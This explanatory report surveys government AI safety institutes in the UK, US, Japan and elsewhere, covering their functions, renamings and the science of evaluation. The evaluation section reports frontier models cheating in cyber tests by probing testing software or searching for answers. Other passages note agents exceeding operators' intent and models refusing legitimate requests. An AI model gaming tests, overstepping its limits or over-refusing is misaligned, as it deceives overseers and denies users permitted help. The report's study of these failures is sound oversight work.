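# What governments are advised to do about AI safety institutes: resources, functions, powers and the science of evaluation

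## What is an AI safety institute, and why do governments set one up?

An AI safety institute is a government or government-backed body whose technical staff test advanced AI systems and study their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared these three and found that each is a technical institution inside government, has a mandate for the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy in general, and has no regulatory powers. The staff pass what they learn to ministers, companies and other governments.

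The institutes' official names vary, and some have changed. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre.

### Frontier models and evaluations

Most of an institute's work concerns frontier models. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 used the term for highly capable general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. By this definition, a frontier model of 2023 would not count as one now. The governments also included some narrow systems (those that do one specific task) that could cause serious harm.

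An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be stopped from doing. To find out whether a model could help somebody break into a company's computers, a tester might build a practice network with known weaknesses, give the model tools and an instruction to get in, let it try many times and record how far it gets. Testers can compare models by giving them the same tasks. In 2026 the AI Security Institute compared the cyber abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, which stay on the developer's servers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap gives governments a rough estimate of how long they have to prepare before a dangerous ability in a closed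 model becomes available to everyone.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), the founding document of the British government's institute, said that the institute would not designate any AI system as "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release one. Its evaluations were to cover four areas: abilities that would help someone do harm, effects on society, the strength of a system's safeguards (the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help), and abilities that might lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving an operator.

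Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of a model before its developer releases it to the public. It matters because the developer can still add safeguards or delay the launch, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The UK institute tests models before and after release. It could plan to do so in 2023 because leading companies had pledged to give its predecessor priority access to their systems. This is voluntary access, which a developer grants by agreement and may lawfully refuse.

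### Regulators and standards bodies

An AI safety institute, a regulator and a standards body do different jobs, although one organisation sometimes does more than one. Suppose an evaluation shows that a new model gives real help with cyberattacks. The institute can tell the developer and warn ministers. A regulator can demand information from the developer and penalise it for breaking the law. A standards body writes the agreed method for measuring such help, which companies usually follow voluntarily, though a law or contract can require them to.

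The European Union combines the first two jobs in its AI Office, which can request information from model providers and apply sanctions under the AI Act, the Union's law on AI. A safety unit inside the office does work much like an institute's. The British founding document, by contrast, states that the institute "is not a regulator". The American government tied its institute to standards work by placing it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency with a long history of developing standards. Araujo and colleagues report that some analysts complain that institutes risk duplicating the work of standards developers.

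### From a taskforce to three institutes

The British institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for the taskforce on 24 April 2023. Foundation models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, are large models that developers train on huge amounts of data and that have many uses. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* presented the project mostly as industrial policy. Ministers wanted "sovereign" British capability, wide adoption across the economy and the first pilots in public services within six months. They also mentioned safety, largely as a condition of the public trust that adoption would need.

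Safety became the priority within months. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to Sunak's 2023 meeting at Downing Street with the heads of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development was surprising "even to them". Ministers told the UK Parliament that the government had renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. In early November, Sunak announced at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute.

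The taskforce's research team and its evaluations moved into the new body. The taskforce's other work, finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British capability, stayed in the science department as policy functions. This separated the people who test AI from the people whose job is to promote it, though both groups still answered to the same minister.

The United States announced its institute at the time of the summit, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The announcement emphasised standards more than the British one did. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the new body would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and would give researchers places to test emerging risks. Japan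 used its 2023 presidency of the G7 to start international talks on AI governance, and in February 2024 it set up its own institute under its Council for Science, Technology and Innovation. Araujo and colleagues judge that the British process leading up to Bletchley heavily influenced all three bodies. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link such bodies in an international network.

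### The new names of 2025

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had since taken office, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explains that the word "security" was meant to reflect a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would gain a team on criminal misuse, working with the interior ministry, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle added that the institute's work would not change. Ten days later, he told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that the new name "better reflects" priorities the team had always had.

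That is only partly right. In 2023 the government gave its institute four initial priorities, one of which included evaluating bias, discrimination and effects on democracy. The other three survived the change. Kyle's statement to Parliament also allowed that danger might come from the models themselves, not only from people who misuse them. The AI Security Institute still studies whether AI systems could copy themselves or evade control, and how people might use them to sway others' views, so its societal work shrank but did not end. The AI Now Institute, a research group, was more critical in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025). It took the new partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning its attention to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security.

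The American change came on 3 June 2025 and was more openly political. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" and promised that these would no longer limit innovators. The statement also committed CAISI to keeping AI systems secure to national security standards. In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) called the language somewhat contradictory and described the change as a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation".

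The tasks Lutnick listed for CAISI departed less from the earlier plans than the rhetoric suggested. CAISI would stay inside NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Two tasks had no counterpart in the 2023 announcement: assessing the AI systems of adversary countries, including for hidden backdoors, and representing American interests against what the department considered unnecessary regulation by foreign governments.

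TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that President Trump officially renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" in late September 2026. By early November CAISI had taken its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, which appears in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The older abbreviation is still handier because it is easier to tell apart from similar abbreviations.

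### The case for a state body

Companies test their own models, as do private and academic groups, but the founding document of Britain's institute gives three reasons for a government to employ its own testers. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, gives much the same reasons, with a disclaimer that its arguments do not represent the organisation's official views.

In 2023 the science department observed that developers' tests followed no common standard of quality or consistency. Two companies could each report that a model posed little risk when one had searched much harder for problems than the other. Most evaluations of the leading models also took place inside the companies that built them, and no one outside, including governments, could verify the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026)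 argues that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by companies or by vendors that the companies choose. "Entirely" seems too strong, because the UK institute also tests models before release, though with the companies' agreement.

This is a good case for testers who are independent of developers, but not yet for making them civil servants, because a university or a charity could also be independent. The federation itself proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators.

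One argument for a government institute is that some tests require knowledge that states keep secret. To judge whether a model's advice would bring somebody closer to a biological weapon, for example, a tester has to know which steps are hard and which published recipes fail. The science department concluded that only governments can run evaluations on matters of national security. Private testers find this argument the hardest to answer, though it applies to only some of the risks an institute covers. It also does not settle which part of the state should do the testing. CAISI's instructions are to lead *unclassified* evaluations and to coordinate with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies, so a country can have an institute that does not do most of its classified testing.

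Governments also need expertise to make policy. The department argued in 2023 that governments could respond effectively to AI only if they understood the technology better than they did. A ministry could buy that understanding from consultants, but without experts of its own it would struggle to tell a good report from a bad one. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (October 2026), Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, recalled that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories and that they achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. In 1833 the state created an inspectorate, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The parallel supports state expertise, but the factory inspectors had laws to enforce and the UK institute has none.

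Even without enforcement powers, a state-run safety institute can put its specialists' technical judgement before the head of government and inform public proposals. In late November 2026, the UK institute wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. Its staff believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. They also warned that no reliable evidence showed current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The next day, Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee and proposed four principles for an international agreement, including independent checks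 on how developers manage risk (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He also credited conversations with the AI companies and other leaders, so the letter was one influence among several.

According to the OECD.AI article, nobody can reliably predict how a model will respond to new inputs or where its abilities stop, and tests that work on today's models may fail on the next ones. This is part of the case for a permanent institute, since a single inquiry would soon be out of date. Araujo and colleagues add that existing agencies are better placed to deal with AI in their own sectors, but that the risks of the most advanced models change quickly enough to justify a separate, dedicated team. They also report objections that such a team may neglect fairness or competitiveness, and that its closeness to industry may affect its impartiality.

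The British government acknowledged in its AI safety institute's founding document that evaluations may not reveal everything a system can do and may be unable to assure anyone that safeguards work. The institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise", and ministers hoped its tests would be an early warning system. This aim is much more limited than certifying that AI is safe, and much of the later advice concerns whether governments should ask for more.

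### Who advises governments

The advice, which ministers can ignore, comes from committees of legislators, advisory bodies that governments appoint, research institutes and academics. A House of Commons committee published a report on AI safety in November 2026, two weeks before Burnham's appearance, and Liam Byrne, one of the MPs behind it, told Burnham that the new principles echoed many of the committee's own. Research institutes can have very different concerns. The Federation of American Scientists is concerned that too little testing is independent of the companies, while AI Now worries about the defence and security purposes that a state institute may come to serve.

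## Which functions do existing institutes share, and which are new ones advised to take on?

Araujo and colleagues compared the British, American and Japanese institutes in October 2024, when the American one had about a dozen staff and the Japanese one was eight months old. They worked mainly from material the institutes and their governments had published, which described plans more often than results. Their study is therefore a better guide to what the institutes were meant to do than to what they had achieved.

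The study gives practical reasons for the traits the three bodies shared. A government body can bargain with companies, which know that refusing to cooperate may lead to legislation, and it can see sensitive information held by other agencies. A technical focus helps with hiring. The American institute recruited Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of models on human feedback, and the British one recruited Geoffrey Irving, another well-known safety researcher. A narrow mandate keeps the body small, and because the body allocates no budgets and imposes no penalties, it needs fewer of the procedures that slow other agencies down.

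These reasons are plausible, but three cases are not enough to test them. The British preparations for Bletchley shaped all three institutes, so their similarity mostly shows that one design spread. The similarity would be stronger evidence if the three governments had arrived at the same design separately.

The study sorts the institutes' work into research, standards and cooperation. Research produces knowledge about what models can do and how to make them safer. Work on standards turns that knowledge into guidance for companies and others. Cooperation shares this knowledge and guidance with the people who can use them, at home and abroad.

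Institutes' research, standards work and cooperation all involve evaluation. Suppose an institute wants to know whether a model would help an amateur with dangerous chemistry. Devising a test to measure this is research. Writing up the test so that any laboratory can repeat it is the first step towards a standard, and running it jointly with another country's institute is cooperation. In 2024, though, only the UK institute had published much about actual evaluations. The US institute had the most detailed plans, and the Japanese institute expected to use tests that others had developed.

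### The three functions in practice

The UK institute is the clearest example of a research body. By 2024 it was working on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. A developer might argue that its model can't cause a certain kind of harm, or that the operator would catch any attempt, and would have to support either claim with evidence. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, lists alignment (how reliably systems behave as intended) and control (how to oversee systems that may not) among its research areas. It also has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. The institute is therefore looking for remedies as well as dangers, and a government that wants only a testing laboratory could leave this research out.

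Standards work has two stages. Developing a standard means finding good practice and writing it down as guidance. Setting one means adopting that guidance officially, sometimes so that a regulator can enforce it. The American institute works mostly on development. In July 2024 it published draft guidelines on the misuse of powerful models, which covered the main threats, how to define risk thresholds and how to prevent model theft. A newer draft from NIST, open for comment until 22 February 2027, covers how to measure "uplift", the extra ability that somebody gains by using AI.

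Existing international standards organisations consult widely and are often slow. Araujo and colleagues expect institutes to contribute speed, money and specialists. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, wants governments to define which kinds of AI standard are missing and to tie them closely to their policy aims. But moving quickly is risky. NIST warned in a 2024 plan, quoted by Araujo and colleagues, that some methods, including red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), might need more work before anyone could standardise them.

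The institutes cooperate mainly through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists its initial members as Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Their experts were to meet for the first time in San Francisco in November 2024. Before that meeting, IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) proposed that the network work on standards, information sharing and evaluations. The members have agreed that tests should cover different languages and cultures because, as the AI Security Institute explains, safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system.

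Araujo and colleagues also count building scientific consensus as cooperation. Their example is the report on the state of AI safety science that 30 jurisdictions commissioned at Bletchley. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the report and the UK institute produced it. It summarises existing research and makes no policy recommendations.

Advice to an institute's own government doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, although it may be what ministers value most. In November 2026, Andy Burnham read MPs a warning from the UK institute's two directors. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, quoted in The Straits Times, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) told him that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Such a letter draws on research, but somebody also has to explain to ministers what the results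 mean and how uncertain they are. The institute employs policy and strategy staff as well as 100 or more technical staff, and some of them came from the prime minister's office.

### How the national bodies have diverged

The UK institute has taken on more since 2024, when it helped develop standards but left setting them to the AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and asked AI companies to work with it on the standards. The standards are still proposals for discussion, and the institute has no power to impose them, but they would move it from measuring what models do towards recommending what developers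 should do.

CAISI has moved further from the 2024 description. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for it: supporting AI adoption across the American economy, shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American systems, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. The list does not include safety research.

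The day-to-day work has changed less than this suggests. NIST announced agreements under which CAISI evaluates models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and it renegotiated earlier agreements to match the new priorities. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* assigned CAISI to work with industry on standards for AI agents, which are systems that take actions on their own. The initiative aims for agents to act securely for their users, work with one another and win enough confidence to be widely adopted, so it serves both security and promotion. The centre is still industry's main contact in government for testing, according to its official description in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

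It is less certain how much of this work the public will see. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described CAISI as a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. CAISI still issues guidance, such as the draft on uplift. Other testers can use this guidance in their own work, but it doesn't include what CAISI found when it tested particular models.

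Japan's institute began with a more modest plan to survey work on AI safety, examine evaluation methods and help create standards, and it stated that it would do no research and development of its own. One early product was a "crosswalk" that shows companies how the requirements of Japan's AI guidelines for business correspond to those of NIST's risk management framework. A table from the same year in *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, by the European think tank CFG, nevertheless classed the institute's role as "R&D". CFG apparently counted designing evaluations as research, whereas Araujo and colleagues meant inventing new tests. A new institute can do much useful technical work without doing so.

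The EU's AI Office, which has enforcement powers, is the other outlier. Araujo and colleagues treat it as related to the first institutes, but CFG argues that it is not a safety institute at all. The European Commission designed the office around the AI Act and gave it the role of a safety institute later, when the international network formed. More than 104 days after its launch, the office had neither a head for its safety unit nor a chief scientist. CFG would prefer a new scientific body to assess risks while the office concentrates on the law. The slow start is weak evidence for such a split, since it might equally reflect European hiring procedures. The complaint that the office's remit is too broad is better founded, because a body that must oversee a whole market and encourage innovation can give less attention to the most capable models.

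In 2024 most of the other bodies were new or still being planned. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre worked on testing, safe design and "content assurance" (showing where and how AI-generated material originated). France assigned its AI Evaluation Center to two existing institutions, one for computer science and one for measurement. The centre was to develop new evaluations, provide facilities for them and run regular testing campaigns, with more emphasis on innovation than its British counterpart. Canada had committed C$50 million over five years and agreed to work with Britain on safety science, but had published little about its institute. South Korea and Australia had joined the network but had announced few details of their plans.

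In October 2024, *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) noted that India was consulting the public about an institute. People there were thinking as much about health, education and agriculture as about the risks of frontier models. China had an AI Safety Network of several organisations, which some researchers treated as the equivalent of an institute. Araujo and colleagues doubted this because they found little government involvement and could not tell whether the network had contributed to the projects on its website.

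They guessed from such cases that a second wave of institutes might emphasize innovation and the benefits of AI more, alongside safety. The clearest example turned out to be the American institute, which was from the first wave.

### What advisers add to the list

Weeks after the United States announced its institute, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the president, set out what the new body should do, starting with research, in *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023). The committee welcomed voluntary help from the consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups that the institute was assembling. But it insisted that the institute's own staff lead the critical research and that sensitive work should not depend on the consortium alone. Otherwise the government would rely on volunteers, some with a commercial interest in the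 findings, for information that much of its AI policy needed.

The committee then suggested areas where the institute could set standards and good practice. Some were close to what institutes already planned, such as red-teaming, authenticating AI-generated content and providing a venue for international agreement. Others went further, including a framework for auditing AI and an "observatory", in which full-time staff and a rotating group of outside experts would monitor how AI advances and how people use it. The committee also suggested exploring a "safe harbor" or a test bed where organisations could share information about tests and adverse events. A safe harbor is usually a legal promise that a company won't be penalised for reporting a problem in good faith. Throughout, the committee wanted the United States to measure the effects of AI on people and society, particularly on marginalised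 communities.

The OECD.AI article of July 2024, *AI Safety Institutes*, has a shorter list that resembles the three functions: evaluate systems, conduct basic research and help information to circulate. Most of the functions it adds are international. Institutes could help less wealthy countries to build technical capacity, supply evidence for the periodic international report on AI safety and advise their governments in bodies such as the G7 and G20. They could also help to define thresholds, such as how much computing power can go into a model before its developer must carry out evaluations, or what level of risk governments consider intolerable.

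In the same month, an Oxford group published *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a memo on a small expert workshop. It reports suggestions that institutes should evaluate models, develop standards and coordinate third parties. The participants also discussed how institutes should work with regulators and handle classified material, and whether several countries might share a regional institute. The memo collects ideas and trade-offs, so its list shows what the experts considered possible more than what they jointly recommended.

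Later proposals, apart from the Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse for testers, put more weight on what happens after a test. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), which grew out of a closed discussion in Athens, calls for infrastructure to monitor and respond to incidents. The group argues that "red lines", the limits that no AI system should cross, stay theoretical unless governments learn what is going wrong in practice. Records of incidents would help governments draw the lines, revise them and notice when somebody crosses one.

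The table sets this advice beside what institutes do. Entries for Japan and Singapore describe their work or plans in 2024.

| Function | Advised by | Done by |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating advanced models | NAIAC; *AI Safety Institutes*; Ziosi and colleagues | UK institute; CAISI; EU AI Office |
| Research on making AI safer | NAIAC; *AI Safety Institutes* | UK institute, in-house and through grants |
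| Developing standards and guidance | NAIAC; *AI Safety Institutes*; Ziosi and colleagues | CAISI; Japan; EU AI Office; UK institute, with new international proposals due |
| International exchange and scientific consensus | NAIAC; *AI Safety Institutes*; Ziosi and colleagues | International Network; UK institute |
| Helping other countries build capacity | *AI Safety Institutes* | UK institute, on offer since November 2026 |
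| Monitoring AI progress and use | NAIAC | UK institute (trends in abilities); CAISI (competition with China) |
| Defining thresholds for risk or regulation | *AI Safety Institutes* | Governments and companies took on risk thresholds at Seoul in 2024 |
| Collecting and monitoring incident reports | NAIAC, in part; The Future Society, for governments generally | EU AI Office, under the AI Act; UK institute and CAISI work on readiness and response |
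| Supporting sector regulators | Ziosi and colleagues; Araujo and colleagues | Partly CAISI and the UK institute, through tests and briefings |
| Auditing frameworks and coordination of outside testers | NAIAC; Ziosi and colleagues; Federation of American Scientists | CAISI, through partnerships |
| Measuring social harms | NAIAC; *AI Safety Institutes* | UK institute, for influence on people's views and resilience |
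| Authenticating AI-generated content | NAIAC | Singapore |
| Promoting the adoption of AI | None of these advisers, as a main task | CAISI |

### Why advice and practice differ

Advisers and institutes agree on the functions at the top of the table. An institute can begin evaluations, research and guidance with its own staff and the cooperation of a few companies. Most of the functions further down depend on other organisations, such as a hospital that notices a fault, a regulator that wants help or a legislature that decides how much risk to accept.

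Incident monitoring shows the difference. At a May 2026 workshop, described in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), NIST distinguished information sharing from incident reporting, which advisers often treat as the same thing. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, which an institute can organise by invitation. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government-designated body, so someone must decide which incidents qualify, who has to report them and to whom. A voluntary arrangement will miss companies that prefer not to report. The OECD.AI article described global incident monitoring as an aim of the new network, but if the network's members receive no compulsory reports, they will learn mainly what their partners choose to share.

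The European Union has gone furthest, since its AI Act obliges model developers to report serious incidents. Britain began to move in the same direction after several cases in the summer of 2026. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute had reported incidents in which agents took consequential actions beyond what their operators intended. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill's regime. Meanwhile, the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were studying how to respond to incidents involving agents, which could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

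In this arrangement, the law would require the reports, and the institute would help interpret them and prepare a response. That seems a better use of technical staff than having them run a reporting office, but it works only if the reports reach them. CAISI's role is also advisory. It has published practices for incident readiness and response, which apply while developers train and evaluate their models.

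Help for sector regulators lags for a different reason. Institutes test general-purpose models for severe risks, while a medical or financial regulator needs to know how a particular product behaves when doctors or banks use it. Araujo and colleagues relay a criticism from researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, who argue that testing a model in isolation cannot reveal its effects in all the places where people use it. An institute could still pass on its methods and explain its results, and Araujo and colleagues suggest that it could help other agencies build their own expertise. A small body could realistically provide that help, but it could not realistically evaluate every medical or financial product.

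One American project, DualChem, comes close to it. The AI company Scale published this benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) in October 2026, and it is meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls it the first from the company's partnership with CAISI. The arrangement also resembles the coordination of third parties that the Oxford workshop discussed. It lets a small institute do more, but it raises the concern that NAIAC had in 2023 about leaving critical work to partners. CAISI's own experts would need to understand such a benchmark well enough to find its faults.

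Auditing is at an earlier stage. The Cabinet Office promised in October to support "AI verification", which means checking claims about how developers built and tested a system, but left the details for later. If governments also adopt Burnham's principle of independent checks, somebody will have to decide which experts qualify, and an institute that already knows the tests is an obvious candidate. It would then be judging private evaluators while competing with them for staff and access to models, so the two roles might need to be separated.

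The table's row on thresholds combines a scientific task with a political one. An institute can estimate how likely a model is to help with an attack, or how closely computing power tracks dangerous abilities. Experiments can't determine how much danger the public should accept, so institutes can leave that decision to ministers and still do the technical work. In Seoul in 2024, governments and companies agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, and CFG pointed out that nobody yet knew how to design them or where to set them.

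Work on social harms has shrunk mainly by political choice. Britain told its institute in 2025 not to work on bias or freedom of speech, and CAISI's five focus areas do not include NAIAC's concern with marginalised communities. Technical staff can study social harms. The AI Security Institute, for example, has published large experiments on the persuasive abilities of conversational AI in the journal *Science*. One programme can evidently cover both social harms and long-term risks, since a national standards group in China asks developers in its guidance to test for ethnic discrimination and to pay attention to models that deceive people or copy themselves.

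The same Chinese guidance lists incitement to overthrow the socialist system among the outputs to test for, which shows why some governments hesitate to have their institutes study social harms. When a state body decides which opinions count as harmful output, its tests can become a tool of censorship. Discrimination in hiring or lending is easier to define, because many countries already have laws against it. A government that wants its institute to study social harms could start with discrimination and work with the regulator that enforces those laws.

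## What does the science of AI evaluation have to work out?

Researchers still disagree about how to run evaluations and how far to trust the results. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) described a joint exercise in which it and Singapore's institute led tests of AI agents. The organisers focused more on the method than the scores, because earlier exercises had shown that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

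The science of evaluation is research into whether tests measure what their makers claim, how precisely, and what the results predict. After an expert workshop on AI agents, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) concluded in the OECD.AI article *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* that many existing evaluation practices suit agents poorly, and called for a research roadmap for measurement. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, also from OECD.AI, describes an emerging consensus across countries that current evaluations fall short. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, want governments and philanthropists to pay for continuous testing outside AI companies. They name the UK institute and CAISI among the bodies that already do part of this work.

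### Validity

A test is valid if it measures the ability its users care about. A model may answer exam questions about viruses very well and still be little help to somebody whose experiment has failed, so its exam score may mislead ministers who want to know how much practical help it can give.

Refusal rates, which developers and academics often use to summarise models' safety, can rank models in the wrong order. *RefusalBench* (2026) compared refusal rates on biology requests with Youden's J, a measure that is high when a model refuses the requests it should and answers the rest. Kimi K2.6 refused most often of all the models tested, but its J was close to zero, meaning it refused legitimate requests almost as often as dangerous ones. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and had a higher J.

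Many benchmarks come with little evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks from leading conferences. According to *One Capability or Many?* (2026), only 53.4% of them offered any such evidence, and 16.0% reported uncertainty or statistical tests when comparing models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reports that 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, meaning researchers used tasks they could easily get.

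Convenience may also explain why some abilities have no tests. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the abilities of concern under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant questions, 61.6% dealt with a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% with reliable performance. None covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. At least one test for self-replication does exist, since AISI announced the RepliBench benchmark in spring 2025. But even a long list of benchmarks may leave out the risks that governments set up these institutes to address.

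The International Network (now abbreviated NAAIMES) published its first best-practice document in July 2026. *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to define the ability precisely before they start, measure its components separately and explain why the chosen tasks represent the ability. Consistent scores aren't enough, because a test may miss the same part of the ability every time.

A model can also pass a task without using the ability the task was meant to test. In AISI's cyber tests, a model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated environment, by hacking within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined sometimes broke the rules, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or probing the testing software for it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety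 institute tried to cheat* reports that five models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, with 475 runs per model. An automated monitor counted these attempts and may have missed some. Asking the models about their behaviour could not replace monitoring, since they called their own cheating wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing results, which they may not have time to do before a model's launch.

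### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. A model may fail a task because it misunderstood the instructions, refused or had a faulty tool, and none of these proves that it lacks the ability. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that found both refusals and tool faults.

The model may also run out of computing power. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and testers usually cap how many a model can use on each task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. For the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual cap. They also let models summarise their earlier work when it grew too long and submit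 up to 999 answers. Scores on difficult mathematics, expert questions and computer tasks kept rising well past the usual caps. Newer models usually reached higher scores with the higher caps, so a fixed cap can hide more ability with each generation.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much the token budget can affect a model's results. It uses a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. On AISI's narrower cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' horizon, at 80% reliability, from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A government that saw only the low-budget figures would have underestimated both how good the models were and how fast they were improving. If a model's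 score is still rising when the tokens run out, officials should treat it as a minimum.

More computing power doesn't always improve a model's results. On a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual computing budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack. In some experiments, the testers also told models whether each answer was right. A hacker often gets such feedback at once, but somebody following a model's advice in a laboratory may wait weeks for it.

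Testers can also try too hard to get a good performance from a model. If they adjust their prompts until it does well on the tasks they're going to report, the score partly reflects the adjustments. NAAIMES suggests dividing the tasks into a handful for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. It calls failing to keep these sets separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

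### Statistical precision

Suppose a model passes 12 of 40 hacking tasks. Its pass rate is 30%, but the 40 tasks are a sample of the many the testers could have set, and another sample would have given a somewhat different rate. The usual measure of this chance variation is the standard error, √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40), which is about 7 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of roughly 16% to 44%. If a ministry had decided to ask for stronger safeguards once a model could pass a quarter of such tasks, it couldn't tell from this result whether the model had reached that level.

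A second model passes 18 of the 40, or 45%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 6 points worse to 36 points better. So although the second model looks considerably better, these totals don't give an official good grounds for telling ministers that it is more dangerous. The results for individual tasks might help. The case would be stronger if the second model had solved everything the first did plus six more tasks than if each had solved many tasks that the other failed.

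To narrow the first model's interval to 5 points either way, the testers would need about 320 tasks, eight times as many. The result might then be 25% to 35%, which would only just settle the ministry's question. If the ministry's threshold had been 80%, the original 40 tasks would have been more than enough. It therefore makes sense to ask what decision a result is for before adding tasks to make it more precise.

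If a model passes none of the 40, its true success rate might still be about 7%, because a model with that rate would fail 40 times in a row in roughly one test out of 18. To bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 1%, the testers would need about 300 failures without a success. They can therefore tell a minister that they found no success in 40 attempts, but not that the model can't do the task.

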